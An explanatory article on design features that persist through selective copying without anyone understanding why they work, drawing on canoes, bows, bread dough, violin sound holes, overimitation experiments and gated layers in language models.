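# Features of tools and AI models that persist because they work, though nobody knows why

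## What does it mean for a feature to work without anyone knowing why?

People who make things often keep a part, a shape or a step because the versions that have it turn out better, even though they cannot say how it helps. Anthropologists have looked for such features in traditional tools and cooking, psychologists have tried to reproduce them in the laboratory, and machine-learning researchers sometimes admit to them in their own work. These features persist through selective retention, in which people keep the variants that gave better results and drop the rest, whether or not anyone knows why the kept ones were better.

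An old example comes from the French philosopher Émile Chartier, quoted in Signal v. Noise's *Against the grain*. He pointed out that boatbuilders copy existing boats, and that a very badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. Good hulls accumulate without any theory of hulls, and Chartier credited the sea with the design. His argument is about what copying could achieve, and we can learn little from it about what any particular boatbuilder knew.

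A newer case comes from neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) replaced one kind of layer (a stage of calculation) in a language model with "gated" versions, which multiply one set of numbers by another. The gated versions scored better on most of the tests. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported that gated layers were widely used in openly released language models, but that the reasons for their advantage were still unclear.

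Researchers disagree about how much technology came about this way. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, accepts that people can retain and refine things they do not understand by copying whoever seems to do best, but leaves open how much causal reasoning contributes. Much of the disagreement depends on what "understand" means.

### Features, causal understanding and causal opacity

A feature is a part, shape, step, setting or behavioural trait of a made thing that could have been otherwise, such as the width of a hull or the hour a baker leaves dough to rest. People have causal understanding of a feature if they can say, or correctly predict, how changing it changes the result. A feature is causally opaque if the people who make or use the thing cannot readily work out what the feature contributes. One practical sign of opacity is that reverse engineering fails. *Cognitive requirements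 of cumulative culture* argues that someone who finds a simple discarded tool, along with traces of its use, may infer how to build another, but that this becomes less and less plausible as the tool's construction gets more opaque.

Whether a feature is opaque depends on the person. *Technological Understanding* (De Jong and De Haro, 2026) calls an artefact intelligible to someone who can predict qualitatively what it will do without running it. A radiologist can predict how changing the settings will alter an MRI image, but to most patients the machine is a black box.

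In *Natural Pedagogy*, the psychologist György Gergely (2010) uses a broader notion, "cognitive opacity", for cases where a learner has no insight into some significant aspect of how or why a practice works. He lists the mechanism, the purpose and the benefit (if there is one) as separate aspects. Separating them is useful because a cook may know what a step is for but not how it works, and the effect that led people to keep the step may differ from the purpose she would give.

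An opaque feature can work because technologies exploit reliable effects of physics, chemistry or biology, which Derex (2022) calls natural phenomena in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*. For example, bent wood stores energy even if the archer has no concept of elasticity.

### Four things a maker may know

Causal understanding comes in degrees. A maker may know:

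1. that the whole works;
2. which features matter to the result;
3. in which direction to change a feature to get more or less of some effect;
4. by what mechanism the feature acts.

Researchers can easily test whether someone knows the direction of an effect. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes interviews with 64 bow makers among the Hadza, a people of northern Tanzania who still hunt with bows. The interviewers asked, for instance, whether a bow with a heavier draw would send the arrow faster, slower or at the same speed. A bow maker can answer that correctly without knowing anything about stored energy.

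Resting bread dough is a good everyday example, because food scientists have studied it closely. A baker who knows only that the whole recipe works can follow every step, including the resting time, and get good bread. But she can't tell whether covering the bowl with a cloth matters as much as letting the dough rest for an hour.

To find out which features matter, somebody has to remove them or change them separately. This can be difficult when they occur together, as when yeasted dough rests and both time and the yeast act on it. *The Self-Enforcing Starch–Gluten System* separates the two by comparing plain dough with yeasted dough. The protein strands in the plain dough shortened by 26.6% over a two-hour rest, so time has an effect even without yeast. Nineteenth-century bakers had a similar problem, because their yeast was a mixture of strains that also contained bacteria. Emil Christian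 Hansen of the Carlsberg Laboratory isolated pure strains in 1879, but *History and Domestication of Saccharomyces cerevisiae in Bread Baking* (Lahue, Madden and colleagues, 2020) reports that few people accepted them. Many believed that bread would taste worse without whatever the bacteria contributed. They had used the mixture successfully for a very long time and could not be sure which parts of it they needed.

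Resting dough longer doesn't always improve it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Changes in Glutenin Macropolymer during Different Dough Mixing and Resting Processes*, measured the large protein aggregates that help give dough its strength. Mixing for five minutes instead of three cut their share from 8.17% to 6.52%. Resting restored some of the loss, but the share peaked at 60 minutes and then fell. The best resting time also depends on which result the baker wants. In the yeasted pizza dough of *Study of Physico-Chemical Properties of Dough and Wood Oven-Baked Pizza Base*, the volume doubled in 16 hours, tripled in 24 and levelled off at around 30, but the dough made the widest pizza discs at four hours, when the gluten (the protein network) was very strong. A baker who has learned from one range of times to rest dough longer could easily go wrong in another.

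Feng and colleagues found that mixing breaks up the aggregates and that the protein chains link together again during a rest, through bonds between sulphur atoms. The amount of these bonds rose and fell with the amount of aggregate (a correlation of 0.80). The cause of the decline after an hour is less certain, but Feng and colleagues propose that it is protein-cutting enzymes in the flour.

People don't have to acquire these kinds of knowledge in the order listed. A chemist could know all about sulphur bonds and still have to find the best resting time for a new flour by trial. But knowing the mechanism helps a maker when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that copying without understanding can keep succeeding while the situation stays the same, but that adapting a technique to new materials or tasks will often require knowing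 why it worked.

De Jong and De Haro make the stronger claim that technology invariably builds on some scientific understanding, mundane or advanced, of the phenomena it uses. Early bread looks like a counterexample if that understanding must include an explanation of why dough swells. The claim is probably true if noticing that dough swells when left alone counts as "mundane" understanding, but then it doesn't imply that anyone knows the mechanism.

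### Three readings of "nobody knows"

"Nobody knows why it works" can mean that the user does not know, that the maker does not know, or that no one alive knows. Each claim needs different evidence.

Users often don't know why their tools work. Most people who flush a toilet, for example, could not explain the siphon. They also tend to overrate what they know. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in which participants rated their understanding of 48 items such as zippers and can openers, wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, and then gave themselves lower ratings. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Part of the reason may be that "How does this work?" is ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic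 Framing* gives the example of someone who asks this while pairing a phone with a wireless speaker and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Asking makers whether they understand an opaque feature is therefore a poor test, and it is better to ask them for predictions about it.

Users can get by without knowing something because somebody else knows it. *Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge* calls this outsourcing, and gives an example of how it can fail. An epidemic killed many older members of the Polar Inuit, and the survivors could not work out how to build certain weapons, parts of their snow houses and a type of kayak. The dead had known how to make these things, but we can't tell from the example whether they also knew why each part of the kayak was made the way it was.

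Most of the argument over traditional technology is about whether the maker knows why a feature works. The claim that no one alive knows is the strongest and the hardest to establish, because a single informed person refutes it. It is somewhat easier to defend for a new technique in a technical field, where the inventors are among the people most likely to be able to explain it, but one inventor's failure to explain it is still only evidence about what that inventor knows.

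A feature can also move from one category to another when science explains it. Bakers had used yeast for thousands of years before Louis Pasteur reported the mechanism of fermentation. *Bacteriophage Challenges in Industrial Processes* dates his report to 1857. After that, somebody alive knew why bread rose, although many bakers presumably went on as before. Lahue and colleagues caution that earlier bakers were well aware that they relied on living things, and very often had names for them. Those bakers therefore knew something about the cause, though they lacked the microbiology.

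Researchers have begun to explain gated layers too. Lyu and colleagues analysed small two-layer networks mathematically and concluded that gating makes training faster. In their experiments with larger models, it did little to narrow the gap between performance on the training data and performance on new data. The benefit of gating seems partly explained for now, because the mathematics accounts for faster training but covers networks much simpler than the ones in commercial use.

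### Tacit skill and forgotten reasons

Tacit skill is one of two other conditions that look like causal opacity from the outside. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we know some things we cannot tell. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example of riding a bicycle, which he can do without being able to say how he keeps his balance. The cyclist still makes the right correction when the bicycle tips, so in practice he responds to causes very well. Likewise, a baker who adds a little flour when the dough feels wet knows something about which way to adjust it, even if she could not explain it when asked. A maker who had to alter a truly opaque feature would have no such skill to rely on and would be guessing.

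This affects how much weight to put on interviews. Questions with fixed answers, like those about the Hadza bows, depend less on a person's ability to put things into words than a request to explain how a bow works. They could still miss knowledge that a bow maker would show only while handling a piece of wood.

The other condition is a reason that someone once knew and others forgot. Gergely tells what he describes as a true story about Sylvia, an excellent cook who always began a ham roast by cutting a section off both ends. Her mother, watching one day, asked why. Sylvia did not know; it was how her mother had always done it. The mother replied that she had never had a wide enough pan. (The story gave its title to a chapter by Gergely and Csibra (2006), in *Sylvia's recipe*'s parent volume on human sociality.)

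The cut served a purpose in the mother's kitchen. Assuming Sylvia owned a bigger pan, it had become a passenger feature in hers, one that does nothing useful and survives because cooks copy it along with the useful steps. One question to the right person was enough to recover the reason. If the mother had died first, nobody could have told from watching Sylvia whether the reason was lost or had never existed.

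### Machine-learning terms

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. *Survey and Evaluation of Converging Architecture in LLMs* (2024) gives the formula for a layer, or row of these units, as Act(xW + b), where x is the inputs, W the weights, b the constants and Act the function. A network is a stack of layers in which the output of one becomes the input of the next.

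Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps so that it does better on example data. Shazeer trained his networks to fill in missing stretches of text, for 524,288 steps with 128 examples in each. The loss measures how bad a network's outputs are, so lower is better. Researchers usually also compute the loss on held-out data, which the network has not trained on, to check that it has not just memorized the examples.

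The optimizer is the rule for changing the weights at each step. In the simplest version, gradient descent, the new weight is w − η × g, where w is the old weight, g is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, and η is the step size. The optimizer and the step size are both features in the sense above, since either could have been different.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Shazeer used several, including GLUE and SuperGLUE, which test language understanding.

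An ablation removes one component of a system and measures what changes. It can show which features matter, but not why. It also has to change only one thing at a time, which researchers do not always manage. In the first stage of training, Shazeer left out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. His standard model averaged 83.80 on GLUE, against 83.28 for the same design in earlier work that had used dropout, and he believed dropout explained the earlier model's worse results. But in the final stage, the earlier team had also trained separately on each task, while he trained on a mixture of tasks, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from dropout.

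A reward signal is a score given to a model's outputs during training to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The score may come from people who rate answers or from a program that checks whether code runs. Traits that tend to appear in high-scoring answers can also become more common, even if nobody meant to reward them.

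## How can copying keep a good design that nobody understands?

Copying alone can improve a design if makers keep producing different versions, some versions work better than others, and people copy the better ones more often. The differences can come from accidents, such as a slip of the knife or a half-remembered instruction. In Chartier's example, the sea determined which boats survived to be copied. A hunter can judge arrows by how much game he brings home, and a baker can judge recipes by tasting the bread.

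For this people need a ranking of outcomes, but they don't need a theory of causes. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) works out how a trait such as arrow length could spread among hunters. Suppose that longer arrows fly better, and that young hunters copy whoever brings home the most game. They can't tell which of his habits matter, so they copy his arrows along with the rest. Then

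change in average arrow length = s × Cov(game, arrow length) + average copying error

where s is how strongly success attracts learners. Cov, the covariance, is positive if hunters with longer arrows tend to bring home more game. No term in the equation stands for what anyone believes about arrows. Unless copying errors shorten them by more, the arrows will get longer even if every hunter credits his success to prayer.

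Copying is only sure to improve the outcome that people use to rank designs. If potters copy the shiniest glaze, glazes will get shinier, whether or not they are safe for food.

In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) reviewed two decades of laboratory work, including experiments in which volunteers improved a wheel. They concluded that selectively copying successful solutions is enough to improve a technology.

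### Copying the successful and copying the majority

Success-biased copying means learning from the people who get the best results. Conformity means copying the most common design at a rate higher than its share of the designs in use. An improvement starts out rare, so learners who only conform will tend to ignore it, while learners who look for success may pick it up from its inventor. But conformity protects learners from the oddities of any one person.

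Learners can combine copying the most successful people with copying the majority. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, describe a young hunter who picks out the three best hunters in the community and then does what most of them do. If only one of the three has a bad habit, the young hunter won't copy it.

People seem to copy others fairly sensibly, at least in the laboratory. Derex and colleagues report that participants conform mainly when they join a new group whose members already know the local conditions, though they conform less than would benefit them most. Participants copy prestigious people only when prestige is a reliable sign of success and they can't observe success directly. Henrich and colleagues cite three experiments in which participants could copy either the most successful people or the majority. Participants preferred to copy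 the successful in two of the experiments. In the third, their preference varied with the person and the task, and they favoured the successful more when some options had clearly higher payoffs. The participants were Western undergraduates, so this is only modest evidence about how people learned to make bows.

### Why useless features survive too

Whether an arrow hits depends partly on luck, so makers who keep whatever seemed to work will also keep some features that did nothing.

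Suppose that a useful feature adds 1 point to a score, and that measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two thirds of measurements fall within 2 points of the true value. If a maker measures the old and new versions once each, the difference between the two measurements has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, which is much larger than the 1-point improvement. The useful feature will look better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless one.

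If she measures each version 16 times and compares the averages, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.7 points. The useful feature then looks better 92% of the time. The useless one still looks better 50% of the time, however many measurements she takes, because its true effect is zero and measurement error is equally likely to make it look better or worse.

More testing therefore helps her keep good features, but it doesn't help her reject useless ones unless she also requires a minimum gain. The table shows what happens if she tries 20 useful features and 100 useless ones.

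| Rule for keeping a feature | Useful features kept, of 20 | Useless features kept, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Looks better, 1 measurement of each version | about 13 | about 50 |
| Looks better, 16 measurements of each | about 18 | about 50 |
| At least 1 point better, 16 measurements of each | about 10 | about 8 |
| At least half a point better, 64 measurements of each | about 18 | about 8 |

Under the second rule, nearly three quarters of the features she keeps do nothing. The third rule removes most of those, but also half the useful ones. To keep more of the useful features while still removing the useless ones, she needs to require a minimum gain and take many more measurements. People who retest machine-learning techniques face the same problem. Slightly harmful features can also be kept: one that lowers the score by a full point will look better 36% of the time after one measurement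 of each version, and 8% of the time after 16.

This example gives traditional makers too much credit by assuming they test one feature at a time. A young hunter who copies a successful man's whole kit doesn't test any feature separately. Suppose the best hunters in a village happen to paint their arrows red. Red paint then has a positive covariance with the amount of game caught, so by the equation above it will spread, even though it has no effect on the hunt. It is a passenger feature, like the trimmed ends of Sylvia's ham.

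Learners who polled the three best hunters would drop the paint only if at least two of them used plain arrows. Otherwise the paint could last until some hunters with plain arrows did just as well and others copied them. Even then, learners would have no reason to avoid paint unless painting took so much work that the hunters who did it visibly fell behind.

### Copying every step

Faithful copying makes sense when a learner can't tell what each step of a technique does. If four of a recipe's ten steps are essential and she doesn't know which, leaving out one at random gives her a 40% chance of spoiling the result. Copying all ten wastes some effort but is safe. If she can see what each step does, she can skip the pointless ones and reach the same result in her own way. Psychologists call this emulation. Derex notes that in experiments with fairly simple tools whose workings were easy to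 see, people made cumulative improvements by emulation, without copying the manufacturing steps.

Psychologists have tested how far people copy steps that do nothing. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) used a box with one hole in the top and another in the front. A reward lay in a tube that a tool could reach only from the front. The experimenter first removed a bolt and pushed the tool into the top hole, where it hit a barrier, then opened a door and fetched the reward through the front. The box came in an opaque version and a clear one, in which anyone could see that the top hole didn't lead to the reward.

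The subjects were 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four from Scottish nurseries. Horner and Whiten recorded what share of each subject's tool insertions went into the useless top hole. These are the medians for subjects who started with the opaque box:

| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 59% | 6% |
| Children | 71% | 80% |

The chimpanzees dropped the useless step once they could see it was useless. Those who started with the clear box mostly kept ignoring the top hole when the box became opaque. In separate tests, the same animals usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that couldn't, so they knew something about contact and barriers. The children kept performing the useless step in both conditions, although other research suggests that children of this age can tell relevant actions from irrelevant ones.

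Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) named this behaviour "overimitation" in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, and tried hard to stop it. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot "silly" actions. For instance, an experimenter tapped a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid to get a toy dinosaur, and praised children who noticed that the feather was unnecessary. He then opened new, mostly transparent puzzle objects, adding some unnecessary actions, and left the room. The trained children performed the unnecessary actions far more often than children who had worked out how to open the objects for themselves.

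Children kept copying unnecessary actions even when they thought the experiment was over. The experimenter gave each child a prize, pretended to be in a hurry, and asked the child to check whether an assistant had put the toys back. The copying did not fall significantly on two of the three objects. On the third it fell, but was still four times as common as among children who had never seen a demonstration. Directly warning another group of 29 children to do only what they had to do made no significant difference.

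Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be causally necessary. Their evidence included an object made of two halves. When a connector joined the halves, children often copied a useless action on one half before getting the toy out of the other. They copied it much less when there was a gap between the halves. The gap should make no difference to children who copy only for fun or company, but it should matter to those trying to work out a mechanism, because mechanical parts rarely act on each other at a distance.

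The rival view is that children copy for social reasons. Horner and Whiten themselves suggested that children are more susceptible to cultural conventions than chimpanzees, and that they may copy a step because the adult meant to do it, even if they can see it does nothing. After children in a pilot study told the experimenter that the game was about copying her, she left the room during the real trials, but the children in those trials copied anyway. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a version of the social view in which children take the demonstration as the way everyone ought to do the task, so they see leaving out a step as a mistake.

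The experiments by Lyons and colleagues are strong evidence against the idea that children merely want to please an adult who is watching. They are weaker evidence against the idea that children copy because they believe it is the proper way to do things, since people often follow rules when alone. The warning counts somewhat against this second idea, because the training had taught the children that "have to" meant "necessary for getting the toy out". But a child might also see two separate objects as two separate tasks, and so skip the first for reasons unrelated to mechanics.

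Adults also copy irrelevant actions. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, visitors to a zoo watched what looked like another visitor open a transparent puzzle box, using some actions that visibly did nothing to open it, and then walk away. Most of the children and most of the adults copied those actions too, without knowing that they were in an experiment. Pressure from an experimenter is therefore an unlikely explanation, but we can't tell whether the visitors thought the actions worked or thought they were customary.

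Which explanation is right matters for a feature's survival. People who copy a step because they believe it works should drop it once somebody shows them it doesn't, while people who see it as the proper way might keep it anyway. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* gives conventions and rituals as examples of what people can learn by copying unselectively, and these have no obvious practical function to test.

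### Why taboos pile up

Prohibitions are especially hard to get rid of because somebody has to break one to test it. Suppose a woman gives birth to a child with a cleft lip, and her relatives go over everything she ate and did during the pregnancy. They settle on rabbit meat, and other pregnant women stop eating it. Cleft lips are rare, so almost all of these women have healthy children, which seems to confirm the rule. If a few women eat rabbit and have healthy children, that proves very little either.

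The reason for the rule can easily get lost. A mother may tell her daughter only that pregnant women don't eat rabbit, since that is all the daughter needs to obey. After a few generations, some people may say that rabbit harms the child's face, others that it brings bad luck, and others that it simply isn't done. Meanwhile, people may add another rule after each new misfortune.

Rules will pile up faster where people insist that every misfortune has a cause. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how the Azande of central Africa explained the collapse of a granary onto people sitting in its shade. They knew that termites had eaten the supports, but they still wanted to know why it fell at that moment, and their answer was witchcraft. People who won't accept coincidence will find more things to blame, and so more things to forbid. The ethnographer Ruud identified over 600 prohibitions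 in Madagascar, covering almost every part of life from pregnancy to building tombs.

Not all taboos can have started this way. Rulers have imposed some, and others may protect people from real dangers. But this process could leave a community with many rules and few reasons for them, even if nobody behaved foolishly.

### How copying loses skills

Copying can lose useful features as well as keep useless ones. In Henrich's model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. Copies also vary, by an amount β, so a few learners end up better than the person they copied, often through a lucky mistake. In each generation the average skill changes by

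−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 comes from the lopsided bell curve that Henrich uses for copying errors. The formula adds up a gain and a loss. The best of N people is on average β ln N above the group's mean, so everyone gains that much by aiming at the best. Copying errors then cost them α − 0.577β on average.

Skill grows only if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). That threshold is about 616 learners for a skill with α/β = 7 and about 1,674 for a harder skill with α/β = 8. If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, people will keep improving at the first skill but start getting worse at the second. Variation in copying helps because more varied mistakes include more lucky ones. Understanding would presumably help too, since a learner who knows what a step is for can repair a bad copy, which lowers α.

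Henrich used the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. He estimated that about 800 to 1,000 Tasmanians would have been learning any given skill. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while people on the mainland had hundreds more. Bone tools had disappeared from the archaeological record thousands of years earlier. Stone tools had become somewhat finer, as we would expect if they were easier to learn to make.

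Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and the history. They argued that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If this is right, they lost an easy skill and kept hard ones, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. This is probably the most damaging objection to the Tasmanian story. In their reply, Henrich and colleagues deferred the Tasmanian case to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it.

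Vaesen and colleagues also objected to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. Many ethnographers have found that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and in simulations where learners copy only their parents, or only the majority, the link between population size and skill disappears. Henrich and colleagues answered that the original paper had already addressed this. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, you multiply the whole formula by p, so skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays at 616 for any p above zero. They added that people commonly learn from their parents first and later update from someone more successful.

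That answer depends on children copying their parents without loss, since the formula gives no decline when p is zero. If they lost as much as other learners do, the average would change by pβ ln N − α + 0.577β. With α/β = 7 and p = ½, the threshold would be around 380,000 learners. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how accurately parents pass on their skills. Still, Vaesen (2012) had earlier tested the robustness of Henrich's model in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* and found that, with some qualifications, it largely held up.

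Comparisons between societies don't settle whether population size affects the complexity of technology. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as environmental risk, and only two found that larger populations had more complex technology. But in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. Henrich and colleagues objected that the negative studies used census figures, while the theory depends on how many people learn from each other, including people in neighbouring groups. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test.

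Having more people to learn from can hinder improvement. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew farther over the generations only when people saw one person's work. Those who saw the work of two or four people had better planes available to copy, but they may have had too much to remember to copy them well.

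## Did the makers of canoes, bows and violins know why their designs worked?

Chartier made his argument about boats in 1908, in a daily newspaper column that he signed "Alain". He was writing about Breton boats, and he reasoned in the manner of Darwin. Rogers and Ehrlich, in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, quote his claim that one can say "with complete rigor" that the sea fashions the boats. Written out in steps, his argument needs one premise that he left unstated, which is step 2 here:

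1. Builders copy every boat from another boat.
2. Copies vary, and later copies inherit the variations.
3. Very bad boats sink before anyone copies them.
4. Therefore bad designs die out and good ones remain.

Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims that someone could check, for instance by watching builders at work or reading a port's records of wrecks, and step 4 follows from them. But to conclude that the sea alone selects the designs, he also has to assume that builders don't choose between them. If builders copy the boats that handle well and ignore the others, they are doing part of the selecting. Whether they do is also a factual question, and his argument includes no evidence on it.

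Step 3 is stronger than it needs to be, because small differences in safety are enough for safer designs to spread. Suppose one hull sinks on 2% of voyages and another on 3%, so they last 50 and 33 voyages on average. If builders copy each boat in proportion to how long it stays afloat, the ratio of safer hulls to riskier ones grows by half with each round of copying. The safer hull would go from 1% of the fleet to more than half in 12 rounds, which would take a century or two if each round lasts ten or twenty years. Sailors who noticed the difference could make this happen much faster.

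### Polynesian canoes

In 2008, the Stanford biologists Rogers and Ehrlich looked for traces of this kind of selection in the canoes of Fiji and ten Polynesian island groups. A single people began settling the region 2,500 to 3,000 years ago, and their descendants lived in relative isolation. Differences between the island groups' canoes therefore give some idea of how much the designs changed after the settlers separated.

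The descriptions came from a three-volume survey that Haddon and Hornell published in the 1930s, which drew on explorers' accounts and canoes in museums. Rogers and Ehrlich listed 134 features and recorded which ones each island group had. They classed 96 as functional, meaning they might affect whether the crew survived. One was how builders attached the outrigger, a float that runs alongside the hull and steadies it. The other 38 were symbolic, such as carved figureheads and inlaid shell.

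To measure how much two island groups differed, they used the Jaccard distance:

distance = features that only one group has ÷ features that at least one group has

For example, if two groups share 12 features, and one has five more while the other has three more, the distance is 8/20, or 0.4. Features that neither group has don't count.

Functional distances tended to be smaller than symbolic ones. A standard test gave odds of about 1 in 76 million of this happening by chance, but it treated the 55 pairs of island groups as independent, although each group appears in ten of them. So Rogers and Ehrlich also relabelled the features at random as functional or symbolic 10,000 times. The difference was at least as large in 56 of these trials, which is good evidence of a real difference, though far weaker than the first test suggested.

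They concluded that functional features had changed more slowly, probably because selection had removed harmful changes. Selection could have been severe. They cite models in which about half the people on long voyages may have died.

Slow change doesn't show that the builders were ignorant, because a builder who understood why a hull stayed upright would also keep it. Rogers and Ehrlich accept this, and say that people would have been careful to retain effective canoes. *Canoes and cultural evolution*, by the archaeologist Shennan, describes two processes that would leave the same pattern. People with bad canoes could have drowned more often, so that their designs were lost, or people could have compared how canoes performed and copied the better ones. Shennan noted that the second process would be far faster, so the timing of changes might distinguish them. But a list of the features each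 island group had doesn't include dates.

The symbolic features are also a poor baseline for judging how fast functional features changed. Rogers and Ehrlich suggest that islanders may have changed their decorations deliberately to set themselves apart from their neighbours. If so, functional features may have changed at an ordinary rate and only look slow by comparison.

Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich (2009) later analysed the canoes in *Inferring population histories using cultural data*. Working backwards from the designs, they correctly identified Fiji as the ancestral region. They also found signs of a serial founder effect, in which each new colony starts with only some of its parent community's designs. Functional features gave stronger results than symbolic ones. This supports Chartier's claim that builders inherit designs by copying. However, *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters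 among Austronesian-speaking peoples* reports that neither the structure nor the decoration of the canoes fits a family tree, and that it is hard to tell selection apart from biases in what people copy.

Borrowing between islands would explain part of the misfit. *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania* (Beheim and Bell, 2011) gives several examples. Builders of the *ndrua*, a large Fijian double canoe, adopted a sailing rig from Micronesia, and Tongans and Samoans then based canoes of their own on the *ndrua*. People in the Society Islands hired canoe builders from the Tuamotus. People who hire foreign builders presumably think those builders make better canoes, even if they can't say why the canoes are better. Chartier's argument leaves out this sort of choice.

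Beheim and Bell also reworked the list of features, merging some and dropping others on practical grounds until 65 were left. They then compared 27 statistical models for predicting which features an island group would have. Some models used cultural history, such as the order in which people settled the islands, and others used local conditions, such as reefs and whether the islands were high or low. Models that combined the two did best, with 99% of the total weight in the comparison. No model predicted decoration well, but only four decorative features remained.

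Their most interesting case for our question is New Zealand. Elsewhere in Polynesia the available timber was narrow, and a narrow dugout capsizes easily without an outrigger or a second hull. New Zealand had much larger trees. The Maori began building single-hulled canoes, and both outriggers and double hulls eventually disappeared. The Maori seem to have known what an outrigger was for and left it out once the hull was steady without it. But they could also have learned that a wide hull didn't need one by trying it. In either case they would have been responding to how the canoe behaved, so the design could have changed without anyone drowning.

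Slow change in practical features may be common beyond canoes. Currie and Mace (2014), in *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates*, compared societies in the Pacific and island southeast Asia with societies in sub-Saharan Africa. Traits that changed relatively fast in one region tended to do so in the other, and traits closely tied to the environment changed more slowly than social traits. This makes the canoe result more believable, but people who understood their environment would produce the same pattern.

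All the canoe studies start from a record of which features were present where. Nobody measured how well the canoes sailed or asked the builders what they thought. Rogers and Ehrlich say that the different outrigger lashings may have suited different waves or depended on the available materials, but that this knowledge has not survived.

### Violin sound holes

Violins leave a better record because many survive with known makers and dates. In *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin*, Nia, Jain and colleagues (2015) collected measurements of 470 violins from the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri workshops in Cremona, made between about 1560 and 1745. They also traced the shape of sound holes back to tenth-century fiddles.

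A violin amplifies its lower notes partly by air resonance, in which air moves in and out through the sound holes, as it does through the neck of a bottle when someone blows across the top. Nia and colleagues showed that most of the air flows close to the edge of a hole. The middle does little, so a long thin hole passes more air than a round one of the same area. They proved that

C = α × L

where C is the conductance (how readily air flows through the hole), L is the length of the hole's edge, and α depends on its shape. In their model of the whole instrument, the power of the sound at this resonance rises roughly as C to the power 1.7.

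Over the centuries the holes changed from circles to semicircles, then to c-shapes and finally to f-shapes. For a fixed area, the edge became about three times as long. Conductance rose by only about 50%, because α fell as the holes got thinner. That was still enough to double the power, since 1.5^1.7 is about 2. The table also includes two later redesigns, by Savart and Chanot.

| Change | Size of the change | Estimated effect on power |
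|---|---|---|
| Round holes to f-holes, 10th to 16th centuries | Edge about 3 times as long for the same area | About doubled |
| Longer f-holes in Cremona, about 1560 to 1745 | F-holes about 30% longer | Up about 60% |
| Savart's violin, 1817 | Edge 34% shorter than on classical f-holes | Down 23% |
| Chanot's violin, 1819 | Edge 30% shorter than on classical f-holes | Down 17% |

The lengths were measured, but the changes in power were calculated from the model. The model's predictions of the resonance's pitch came within about 1% of average measurements from 26 surviving Cremonese violins, which is one reason to trust it.

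To find out whether the makers needed a plan, Nia and colleagues compared how fast the holes lengthened with the size of ordinary copying errors. MIT's *Power Efficiency in the Violin* puts the error at about 2%, because a maker cutting thin wood with a knife never reproduces a hole exactly. Suppose a workshop makes two violins and copies the one with the longer holes to make the next pair. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, the longer of two holes will be about 1.1% longer than average. Nia and colleagues assumed ten generations of violins a year, which would allow the holes to lengthen by about 11% a year. They actually lengthened by about 0.15% a year, so accidents and selective retention could easily have produced the change.

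The assumed length of a generation matters because a workshop might have kept the same model for years. If a new generation came only every ten years, choosing the better of two violins would lengthen the holes by about 0.11% a year, which is slightly too slow. Choosing the best of three would lengthen them by about 0.17% a year, which is fast enough. The conclusion therefore holds even if the assumed generation is a hundred times too short, provided the makers chose consistently.

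But this test can't show that the changes were accidental. Slow change fits either accident or cautious planning, though fast change would have been evidence of planning. Nia and colleagues say their results are also consistent with makers who deliberately made small changes, no larger than their usual errors, to avoid wasting an instrument on a bad idea. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* treats the slowness as critical evidence about how the violin developed, because a sudden insight might have changed the holes quickly. The slow change is reasonable evidence against a sudden redesign, but it does not rule out a maker who believed that longer holes were better and lengthened them slightly each time.

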